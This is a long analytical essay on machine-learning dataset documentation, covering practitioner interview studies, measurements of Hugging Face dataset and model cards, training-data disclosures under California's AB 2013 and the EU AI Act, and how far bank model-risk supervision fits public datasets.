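
### Why people trust the code

Heger and colleagues found notes about datasets in wikis, team notebooks, slides, emails, newsletters and text files stored beside the code. Many data scientists thought the code that produced a dataset was its best documentation, and one called the code the "source of truth". This preference makes sense if the only alternative is a separate description that may be out of date. The code determines what is in the data, so when the two disagree, the description is usually wrong.

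But code leaves out much of what a stranger needs. The table applies this to the loan file.

| Fact about the loan file | Does the code show it? | Who is likely to know it? |
|---|---|---|
| A loan counts as a default after 90 days | Yes | The developer |
| Blank payment histories become zeros | Yes, to a careful reader | The programmer who wrote the extract program |
| 6% of borrowers have blank histories | No; someone has to count them in the raw extracts | Whoever last counted them |
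| The bank did not check incomes before 2014 | No | Branch staff from that period |
| Applicants whom the bank turned down are missing | Perhaps, if the code removes them | Lending managers |
| The credit bureau does not disclose how it matches records | No | The person who manages the contract |

A written description can cover all six facts, but it goes out of date when the data change. Heger and colleagues asked for participants who worked with static datasets, though ten of the 14 chose to document one that grew continuously. Questions about the number of records or the period they covered therefore had no fixed answer. If the bank added 1,000 loans a month to its file of 48,000, the number in the datasheet would be a fifth too low within a year. One participant said they would have little confidence in a two-year-old datasheet. People who expect such doubts from readers have less reason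 to write one.

Staff turnover makes this worse. Chang and Custis heard about a model that changed many times within a few months. Its owner then left the company, and the remaining staff struggled to update the documentation. Getting information from owners who had changed teams or left was a major challenge, especially at larger companies and for organisations documenting older systems.

Poorly connected tools also add to the work. In Chang and Custis's interviews, one data scientist described writing new code for each question about a column of data, then copying the result into a document. Another interviewee said that when tools do not connect, people either build the connection themselves or do everything by hand. A tool that filled in the counts would save time, but someone would still have to explain why the bank had not checked incomes.

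*Symphony* (2022) criticises formats such as datasheets for being static documents, separate from the data, that people must update manually. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning into use. Incomplete and outdated documents were a major concern, and the documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for teams to understand the data.

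The material that needs documenting has since become more varied. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, an interview study from September 2026, covers source datasets as well as synthetic data, labels that models assign, models' judgements of other models, and the information that AI agents use as they work. In 2020, some of Heger and colleagues' participants were already unsure what counted as one dataset when they had combined several. That question is presumably harder to answer when part of the data comes from a model that its supplier keeps changing.

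### What readers and writers learn

Nearly all of these findings depend on who agreed to an interview. The sample in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of the difficulties data practitioners face under European data and AI law, leans towards men and larger companies. Its authors acknowledge that interviews capture perceptions, not what organisations do. *Right the docs* (2023), by Reid and Williams, has a small, hand-picked sample and covers only public voice datasets. Participants in both studies may want better documentation tools and still not use them.

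Karen Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020) and a 2021 article on the same work describe an experiment in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers thought aloud while examining an unfamiliar dataset for a hypothetical facial recognition project. Some had a datasheet and others did not. Those with a datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. After spotting an issue, they also relied heavily on the datasheet to try to understand it.

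Boyd's experiment is the best evidence that a datasheet can inform a reader. The comparison group had the same task and data, so the engineers' general interest in ethics can't easily explain the difference, unless the two groups happened to differ. But Boyd wrote the datasheet for the study. Ten of the 11 datasheets in Heger and colleagues' exercise lacked consistent detail, and a reader would presumably have learned less from those. Readers may also mention consent simply because they have just read the word in the datasheet.

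The experiment also gave participants the document and time to look at the data, whereas at work many people do not read the documentation available to them. One of Heger and colleagues' participants said that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. A participant in Chang and Custis's study said that most clients seemed to be the kind of people who call technical support before they read anything. Asking a colleague is often quicker, and the colleague can answer the exact question, but this stops working when the colleague leaves.

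Boyd measured what engineers noticed and how they made sense of it. In the loan example, an engineer might notice the note about blank payment histories, call it worrying and use the file anyway. An experiment could test for this by asking engineers to build a model and counting how many corrected the zeros. That would come much closer to measuring a changed decision, the last of the five tests.

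There is weaker evidence that people learn from documenting their datasets. Some of Heger and colleagues' participants found the questions thought-provoking, and one began thinking about other datasets. But participants generally did not connect the questions with possible harm from AI until an interviewer prompted them. One participant thought that recording past uses of a dataset might make people less creative about new ones. These results are discouraging because Gebru and colleagues designed the questions partly to encourage reflection, although a rushed exercise in a Word document was a poor setting for reflection.

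### Templates, tools and pressure

The people who propose new formats know about these problems. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues conceded that datasheets would necessarily create extra work for dataset creators, who were likely to produce them only if the process was integrated into their existing work. They also expected difficulty with datasets that change. They argued that, in return, creators could show that they took transparency seriously and would communicate better with users. The first benefit matters most to a company or university that publishes data, and much less to an engineer whose dataset is used only internally.

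Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), in *Data Cards*, drew lessons from deploying more than 20 cards, which are structured summaries of a dataset for readers with different levels of expertise. They respond to the objection that cards add fields by arguing that a good card explains things nobody can discover by examining the data. They want a wide range of people to help develop the dataset and the card early on, and think this would lead to more deliberate choices about what to automate. That could reduce the integration problem, but involving more people takes more labour. In their conclusion, they describe the evidence for the format, from two case studies, as "qualitative and anecdotal".

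The accompanying Data Card Playbook sets out group activities, such as evaluating drafts and identifying who will read the card. *Power to the People* (2022), a critical study of public participation in AI, credits these activities with giving people a chance to reflect. It objects that participants get predefined roles and very clear tasks, because the aim is to improve the dataset rather than to give people a say in it. Clear tasks may be an advantage for someone mainly interested in better documents, since several people in Heger and colleagues' study did not know which answers they were responsible for.

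Templates can also be too long for the people who use them. Nine of the 24 people whom Chang and Custis interviewed adapted public templates to their own needs. One team shortened a template because it had too many questions and some were hard to answer. Cutting questions saves time, but the hard questions may be the valuable ones. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues describe a condensed version of the datasheet that dropped the questions meant to make creators reflect, without discussion of the loss.

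Some tools are designed to fit documentation into existing work. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* presents one that nudges data scientists to think about documentation while they are still developing a model, which should make them less likely to leave it until late. *Symphony* describes interactive displays that include samples of the data and work on platforms practitioners already use. A display of the loan file could show how many borrowers had a zero for missed payments, but it could not show which zeros had replaced blanks unless someone had recorded the difference.

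People who document datasets want much more automation. Heger and colleagues were reluctant to automate everything, because a tool that answers every question gives people no reason to think. They recommend automating simple items, such as version histories and legal approvals, and leaving judgements to people. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues add that automation can shift work without reducing it, since someone has to check the output.

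They go further and call for a pause in designing new documentation tools, so that researchers can study why organisations do not support existing ones. Their own field, human-computer interaction, would lead that work, so they have some stake in the proposal. The proposal is still reasonable given how little the 51 tools have been tested, though a complete pause would also stop work on tools that fill in counts and dates, which practitioners say they want.

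Managers have other means of getting documents written. Chang and Custis collected examples from their interviewees:

- Reviewers require documentation before a product launches.
- The project plan lists it as a deliverable.
- Developers get it as an ordinary task, with a ticket to close.
- Teams build their meetings around the document.

The last two methods address both problems because they make the writing part of the normal working week and give it some visible credit. An engineer told Chang and Custis that closing the ticket was a reward. But these accounts come from people who liked the methods, and nobody compared documents from before and after the methods were adopted. As with a bank's template, a team can satisfy a launch review with stock phrases if the reviewer checks only that a document exists.

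One team in Heger and colleagues' study started documenting data without being told to, after it had developed a model with a dataset whose origin nobody had recorded. A member described that data as very useful but "useless" without documentation. The team created its own short datasheet, a text file that it kept beside the code, though its members considered their practices informal and incomplete.

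One interviewee told Chang and Custis about a team in which business analysts wrote requirements, developers built to them, and testers checked the result. An analyst who wrote poor requirements soon heard about it, because the next person could not work from them. Dataset creators seldom hear complaints so quickly, because the person who most needs their explanation may arrive years later, after the creators have left.

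## Counts of what published dataset documentation contains

Interviews can explain why documentation is thin, but they reach only a few dozen people at a time. Counting what published documents contain can show how widespread the problem is. Most of these counts cover Hugging Face, where documentation is largely voluntary. European and Californian law now also require AI developers to describe their training data, so researchers can compare voluntary documentation with documentation required by law.

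### What people fill in

Most of the newer counts concern model cards, which describe a trained model and may include a section on its data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1,247,149 of them. Half have fewer than about 240 words, but a few very long cards raise the average to 436. One has about 2.8 million words and was probably generated automatically.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports an average completeness score of 54 out of 100 for 97,940 AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. The researchers generated the lists from the public pages of Hugging Face models. They concentrated on models that other people had reused, so a random sample might have scored lower. Model-card documentation was one of the weaker categories. Its scores correlated strongly with the total scores (0.888),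 partly because the card counts towards the total.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), by Yang, Liang and Zou, examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Descriptions of the dataset made up 36.2% of the text, and descriptions of its structure made up 33.6%. The section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover social impact, biases and known limitations, made up only 2.1%.

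*AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents a system that generates cards automatically, reports a similar pattern in a newer set of data cards. These were fairly complete on the dataset's details, structure and collection, but thin on privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations. For the invented loan file, the fuller sections would give the number of loans and the meaning of each column. The warning against using the file for small businesses would belong in a section that is often nearly empty.

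An average over all cards can exaggerate how often users come across an incomplete one, because much of the missing documentation belongs to datasets that hardly anyone uses. Yang, Liang and Zou found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The gap may exist because readers push authors to write more, or because large organisations are better at both documenting and promoting their data.

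Model cards have similar gaps. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had a card. Card authors filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

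The counts differ on some points. *AdaQE-CG* found almost nothing about performance in its model cards, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards. The two papers used different samples and probably different definitions, so the exact percentages matter less than the repeated shortage of material on limits and harms.

### Full forms with little in them

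A program that counts filled fields cannot measure whether the text is useful. Suppose it gives one point for each of ten headings with text beneath it. The stock paragraph about the loan file's "robust quality controls" would score 10 if it were spread across all ten headings, while the careful account that reports the 2,880 blank payment histories would score 8 if the writer left two headings empty.

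*AI Transparency Atlas* separates detailed entries from those that only mention a subject. This improves on a simple count of filled fields, but a detailed entry can still be wrong. In a 2024 audit of more than 1,800 text datasets, Longpre and colleagues found that popular hosting sites omitted licence information more than 70% of the time and had an error rate for licences above 50%. Counting filled licence fields would have missed the errors.

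Some entries do not address the question. Microsoft's published data summary for its Phi-4 model has a structure close to the European template. Blankvoort and colleagues found the sentence "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" where readers would expect to learn whether the company had used public data.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has a milder version of the same problem. Its entry on dataset purpose describes the company's mission to unite emotional intelligence and IQ. Any of its datasets could presumably serve that mission, so the entry doesn't explain why the company chose these ones.

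### Twelve topics in California

Inflection wrote its statement to comply with AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Civil Code section 3111, developers must post on their websites documentation about their training data. This requirement applies to generative AI systems, including free ones, released to Californians since the start of 2022, and again before each substantial modification.

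Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts twelve topics. Developers have to cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether they bought or licensed them
- what the data are for, what kinds there are and roughly how many data points
- whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
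- how and why they cleaned or processed the data
- when they collected the data and first used them, and whether they used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model or other program generated

The list resembles the questions in a datasheet, but developers can answer it much more briefly. Legislators originally wanted "a description" of the datasets. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), legislators weakened this to "a high-level summary" after opponents objected that the bill was not feasible, used vague terms and gave trade secrets too little protection. They later allowed developers to give ranges instead of exact numbers.

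Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism of its own. According to Popular AI, a state assembly committee expected enforcement through California's general unfair competition law, and the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

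### The European template

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025.

Companies must follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". The template is a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the company and the model, with tick boxes for the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video. The second covers data sources, including large public datasets, private data, user data and synthetic data. Companies that crawled the web must also name their crawlers and summarise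 the most relevant domain names. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

The Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, mainly to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights.

Neither the Californian list nor the European form has a specific item for known errors, biases or unsuitable uses, so a developer could comply with both laws without documenting them. These subjects are also among the least covered in voluntary dataset cards.

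European enforcement is much stronger on paper. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over these companies on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty began. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) confirms that the enforceable duties include the training summaries.

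The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, described supervision before August as very cooperative and wrote that the office now expects companies to have drafted the necessary documents. A request for information is an early step in supervision, not a finding that a company broke the law.

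### Summaries that came just before the fines

The period between the start of the duty and the start of enforcement is a rough test of what penalties add to compliance. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days after the duty began, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that both companies and the French developer Mistral had published only brief descriptions of their training data, which fell far short of the template.

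In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI but found none. They found four from smaller projects and companies, as well as Microsoft's document.

The large companies' summaries then appeared close together. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family is dated 2 July, more than seven months after Gemini 3 launched. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. Google's summary for Gemma 4 (2026) is dated 31 July, two days before enforcement began.

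This is good evidence that the prospect of enforcement produced documents that the legal duty alone had not. In January, OpenAI and Google had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements, and the year's delay was meant to give companies time. But it was possible to complete the form, since smaller developers, including a Swiss research initiative and a Polish volunteer project, had already done so.

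In California, by contrast, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted disclosures around the time AB 2013 took effect, although the law has no penalty of its own. This may be because complying took very little work. OpenAI's entire California disclosure has fewer than 300 words.

### One company under two laws

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems at once. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a single model in seven pages. Because the same company wrote both, comparing them is more informative about the two laws than comparing documents from different companies would be.

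| Subject | California | European Union, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Public datasets named | None | Common Crawl |
| Web crawler | Not mentioned | GPTBot |
| Websites crawled | Not mentioned | Categories such as "legal and government resources" |
| Commercial licences | Data from partnerships with third parties | A tick beside "Other" instead of yes or no |
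| User data | Yes, with an opt-out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, with an opt-out |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, partly from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
| Dates of collection | From about 2018 until today | Crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026; some other data up to August 2026 |

OpenAI disclosed more under the European law, mainly in response to the form's narrow questions. It named its crawler and the models that generated some of its synthetic data. Its answers were mostly general where the form allowed that. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it listed kinds of website and no domain names.

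Even the answers that look precise cover wide ranges. The highest band on the form is "more than 10 trillion" tokens (words or pieces of words), so a company with 11 trillion and one with 100 trillion would tick the same box. OpenAI also ticked the highest band for images, audio and video.

OpenAI wrote in its California document that it began collecting data in about 2018, but the crawled data in the European summary go back to 2013, before the company existed. The earlier pages probably came from someone else's archive, but outsiders have to guess because neither document includes a sentence explaining the difference.

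The European summary is somewhat more specific than the Californian one. It identifies a model, a public dataset and a crawler, whereas most of the Californian text could describe any large AI developer. An outsider could not reconstruct the data from either document. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but OpenAI does not explain which pages it kept or how much of the total they made up.

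Neither law requires full reconstruction. Many people who want these disclosures have a simpler question, such as whether a developer used their own work. An illustrator can't learn this from even an accurate list of source categories. Shen and colleagues distinguish between documentation of a dataset and access to it. The weakest kind of access would be a service that tells people whether the dataset contains a web page, book or drawing they submit.

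The European summary was current when OpenAI published it, one day before the model's release in September 2026. OpenAI states that the types and quantities of data in the summary apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. A document with vague answers can pass a test of whether it is up to date because it contains little that could change. An exact count would go out of date as soon as OpenAI added data, but "more than 10 trillion tokens" will stay true however much it adds.

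### Other developers' disclosures

Google's California disclosure is also short and covers generative AI across its products, from advertising to YouTube. Shen and colleagues note that Google did at least directly acknowledge that its datasets may contain copyrighted material and personal information. They found Anthropic's disclosure the most detailed of the three, as it gave some information on how the company acquired and processed its data. But the law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI identified specific datasets, and thought both had written their disclosures to satisfy the statute without exposing trade secrets.

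Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* claims that an AI model wrote the disclosure. The claim relies on a commercial AI-text detector, which can be wrong, though the file's title still contained the word "draft". An AI-written disclosure could be accurate, but it would be less likely to have made anyone at the company think about the data.

Blankvoort and colleagues made the most systematic assessment of the European summaries. They divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether a company gave its name and, separately, its contact details. They scored each answer 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and gave the important questions more weight. They assessed both transparency, meaning whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, meaning whether readers could find and understand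 it.

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The scores show that a developer can fill in the form well, but they can't establish what developers normally do, because only a handful of documents existed in January and most came from projects committed to openness. It is also unclear whether Microsoft intended its document to fulfil the legal duty. Bria's score was high partly because it used only licensed data, so many of the questions did not apply and the form was easier to fill in.

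One evaluator scored each document and a colleague then checked the scores. They recorded no disagreements, but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had scored the documents separately. They also worked from public documents, and Shen and colleagues explain that statements in these documents are extremely hard to verify from the finished model. A summary could therefore earn a high mark for correctness and still leave out an embarrassing dataset.

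### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual assessment, run mainly by academic researchers, of how much large AI developers disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

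The fall is partly due to changes in the Index. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted a report. Most companies scored in both years lost points, including 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI, but many of the questions were different.

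Twenty of the 2025 indicators concern the acquisition, processing and properties of data. They are more specific than most of AB 2013. For public datasets, for example, the Index requires a company to name its five largest sources by volume. Some points are easier to get. Google earned one by naming its web crawlers and explaining how websites can opt out, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

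Earlier results on data were also poor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an average of 32% for data sourcing in the 2024 Index, the year companies' overall scores were highest.

The 2025 scores predate both AB 2013 and European enforcement, so they are a baseline for assessing the two laws. Disclosure was mostly voluntary at the time, and scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask about data before they buy. The largest developers scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

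### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Lack of time and lack of credit for the work, the usual obstacles to documentation, do little to explain why a company with its own lawyers publishes a seven-page summary, and such companies have other reasons to be brief.

One reason is competition. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that training datasets are valuable because they are not public. Later in the case, xAI argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. This is plausible for an unusual source that competitors have overlooked, but much less so for Common Crawl, which any competitor can download. IBM's score also suggests that a company can disclose extensively and still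 run a business, although IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main product is a leading model.

The other reason is the risk of lawsuits. A developer that names a dataset containing pirated books gives the books' authors a reason to sue, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. In a discussion of AB 2013, AINews warned that mandatory disclosure might reveal further infringements. Companies seldom give this reason themselves, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, a copyright lawyer at OpenAI, told California legislators that they should not require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data.

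Legal risk explains some of the vaguest answers better than trade secrecy does. OpenAI's list of website categories would be of little use to competitors or copyright holders. A list of domain names would help copyright holders more than competitors, because a competitor could already guess most of the large websites, while a publisher needs to know whether its own site is included. This motive also creates a problem for the European law, because companies have the most reason to be vague in the cases where the law is meant to help people enforce their rights.

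xAI has not yet persuaded a court. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 during the lawsuit, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). PPC Land reported that the judge accepted xAI's right to sue but found its claim that the law takes its trade secrets too abstract. The judge also treated the disclosures as likely commercial speech, which the US Constitution protects less strongly than political speech. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

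The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supports AB 2013, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. California's lawyers made a more modest defence, telling the court that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, one judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end. If California wins by arguing that the law requires little, it may find it harder to tell OpenAI later that 300 words are too few.

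## How far the banking precedent fits datasets

Disclosure laws require companies to publish documents about their training data, but they do not provide a competent reader who can demand changes. At banks, internal validators and government examiners filled this role. The banking precedent is appealing largely because of these readers, but public datasets differ most from bank models in lacking them.

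### Why AI writers look to banks

*Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018) draws on the 2011 guidance for a short template that any organisation using machine learning could follow. It says that once an organisation has assigned roles, nothing matters more for managing risk than understanding the data. The template includes "data owners", who are responsible for the data, and validators, who review the work of both data owners and data scientists. A checklist includes questions for the people who built a model about how someone could obtain or recreate its training data, and for auditors about whether they have enough authority to withdraw a risky model. Three of the four writers had ties to Immuta, which sells data-management software, so those three had a commercial reason to recommend more data governance.

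The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary standards, borrowed from the same source. In a 2022 publication on bias in AI, NIST recommended effective challenge, accountability for named individuals, and pay and promotion that reward work on risk. It also suggested that people are more careful with a document that carries their contact details. In its later Playbook, a collection of suggested actions, NIST lists the 2011 guidance and "Datasheets for Datasets" as references for the same item on documentation, though this does not show that either one worked.

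Other papers argue that the banking principles apply outside finance. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies them to safety-critical models, where the goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) states the argument most strongly: "Nothing in the discipline is intrinsically financial."

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which later called for the guidance to be repealed, recommended it to other industries in a letter to NIST, writing that the guidance's core concepts "could be applied more broadly" (BPI, 2021). But BPI was also telling bank regulators that AI needed no new regulations, and praise for the existing guidance supported that argument.

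In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills wants governments to copy bank supervision itself. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees and delay a release. Wills concedes that supervisors might become too deferential to the industry or use their discretion arbitrarily.

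*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, argues that the cost would be manageable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and only three to six US companies work at the frontier of AI. Neither proposal gives dataset documentation a large role. According to the essay, supervisors would probably want training data only in some circumstances, such as to check for tampering.

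### What the doubters say

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) treats the 2011 guidance as a case study. Flexible guidance can be more technically nuanced than a rigid rule, but it might work best where regulators and industry want the same thing. Some people argue that this is true of finance, because neither side directly benefits from misused models. O'Shaughnessy thinks the approach may be less likely to succeed where the two sides' interests are more opposed.

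The studies of capital models suggest that interests diverge even in finance, since a bank can gain from a low estimate of risk. With datasets, whether interests diverge probably depends on what is being documented. A company that trains a product on a dataset wants to know about wrong labels, because they make the product worse. It has much less reason to record that it lacked permission to use the data, because the record could help someone sue. Bank-style guidance therefore looks more promising for documenting the quality of data than their origin.

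The banking precedent may also fit poorly when datasets change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) argues that the bank regime assumes, mostly without stating it, that a validated model will behave consistently until its next review. Sharma (2026) made a similar point about AI agents in February, while describing the 2011 guidance, which the agencies withdrew two months later, as one of the few stable reference points in the field. Datasets that grow every month have the same problem, because a careful description can become wrong before its next review.

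*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* compares frontier AI with banking before the 2008 crisis and identifies two gaps. An organisation can find a risk and fail to act on it, as JPMorgan did when it ignored a warning about a spreadsheet. Reviewing models one at a time can also miss a problem building up across an industry. The second gap matters a great deal for datasets, because a hundred organisations can train on the same flawed file, review their own models carefully and all make the same mistake.

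Some doubts concern bank supervision itself. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026) takes up that question after regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank in 2023. These were three of the four largest bank failures in US history by nominal assets. Tarullo is a former Federal Reserve governor, which makes it hard to dismiss the question as a lobbyist's complaint.

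The precedent has also weakened since many of its supporters cited it. According to Orrick, Colorado's AI Act as first passed exempted banks from several provisions only if the guidance or regulations that applied to them imposed requirements at least "substantially equivalent" to the Act's. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the 2026 guidance sets no "enforceable standards", so that text alone probably could not have met the condition.

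### Who pays for the work

The 2011 guidance told banks to reward good documentation, but there is no public evidence of how many did. There is better evidence that banks had the advantage of paid readers. The largest banks each employed about 115 people to validate models, and a developer at one of them knew that a validator would probably have questions about the documentation. Most people who publish datasets have no colleague assigned to review their documentation.

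An employer could copy some of this cheaply. Burt and colleagues recommend that validators also build models on other projects, mainly to spread expertise. This would also give each developer some experience of relying on other people's notes, which might improve documentation more than a small bonus would.

The financial incentive is harder to copy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* limits its claim to cases where the institution that uses a model bears the cost of the model's errors, as the bank in the loan example does. Suppose an analyst spends five days documenting the loan file, at a cost of $4,000, and discovers that the bank has underestimated its losses by $670,000. The work pays for itself if the discovery lets the bank avoid even 1% of that amount. If a university published the same file, it would pay the $4,000 and other people would get the benefit.

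A company that builds a dataset for its own models is in much the same position as the bank, at least for errors that damage its products. The comparison on labour is therefore reasonable for in-house training data but poor for data that people give away.

### Approval and inventories

*Towards Self-Regulating AI* (2020) describes how financial companies usually govern a model. Staff rate its risk, then validate it, which includes verifying the code and the data sources. After approval, they review its outputs quarterly, half-yearly or yearly, depending on the risk. Approval helps with the integration problem because it gives documentation a deadline within the project, but it doesn't solve it entirely, as the late changes to the Federal Reserve's stress-test models showed.

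The creator of a public dataset can often upload it with a nearly empty card because nobody has to approve the documentation first. A hosting site could refuse incomplete cards, but uploaders would probably fill them with more stock phrases or go to another site. Requiring a review before people use the data seems more promising. For example, a company could forbid its developers to train on any outside dataset until a colleague has reviewed the documentation. The company wouldn't need the uploader's cooperation to do this, but the reviewer might find that nobody can supply the missing facts.

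Public datasets have no good equivalent of a bank's model inventory. In the Playbook, NIST traces inventories of AI systems to model risk management and warns that a partial inventory may not provide the value of a full one. A bank can aim for a complete list because it decides which models it runs, although some large banks still didn't have one in 2013. Nobody can list every copy of a public dataset. A hosting site can count downloads and record the uses that people choose to report, but it cannot detect when someone renames a file and merges it with another on a private computer.

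### Readers with and without power

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that effective challenge loses its value unless the people doing it have competence, an incentive to look for flaws and the influence to act on them. A bank validator can have all three. Someone who downloads a dataset may be competent and highly motivated, but usually can't make its creator correct errors. They can decline to use the data, but the errors will still be there for the next person.

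Public data do have the advantage that many strangers can examine them. Someone who downloads the loan file might notice that surprisingly few borrowers have missed a payment, but would still need the creator's help to learn which zeros were originally blanks.

O'Shaughnessy's other case studies show two ways to ensure that documentation has a reader with some power. One is a 2019 Idaho law on tools that estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial. The law opens all the documents, data and records behind these tools to public inspection, and bars developers from withholding information as a trade secret. Its intended readers include defence lawyers, who have a strong incentive to look for flaws and can raise them in court.

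Colorado instead has insurers explain their use of outside data to the state regulator in confidence. This protects trade secrets and customers' privacy, but the public must rely on a regulator with few staff to oversee hundreds of insurers. Most public datasets have no place for readers to take a complaint, which the Idaho approach requires, and no regulator who can understand the answers, which the Colorado approach requires.

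Confidentiality can also encourage developers to be more candid. When a bank developer records that a program turned blanks into zeros, only colleagues and perhaps an examiner will read it. If a company publishes the same sentence, competitors, journalists and potential litigants can read it too, so the company's lawyers may remove it. Legislators who want both candour and public access might ask for a detailed document for a regulator and a shorter one for everybody else.

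Continuing examination would be the hardest feature of bank supervision to reproduce for public datasets. The Federal Reserve could assign teams to eight companies it already supervised. Dataset creators include students and volunteers in many countries, and a US examiner would have no authority over most of them. A supervisor could examine a handful of large AI developers, including their records of the public data they have used, but this would improve the developers' files rather than the original datasets.

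### Banks have this problem too

A bank that buys data, like someone who downloads a dataset, did not collect the data and cannot inspect the supplier's records. Most risk leaders told RMA that vendors' documentation was inadequate on data, yet hardly any respondents to ProSight Financial Association's survey had recently dropped a vendor over such failings. These customers had money, trained validators and examiners who expected them to ask questions. If they could not get good answers, people who download data for free are unlikely to do better by asking.

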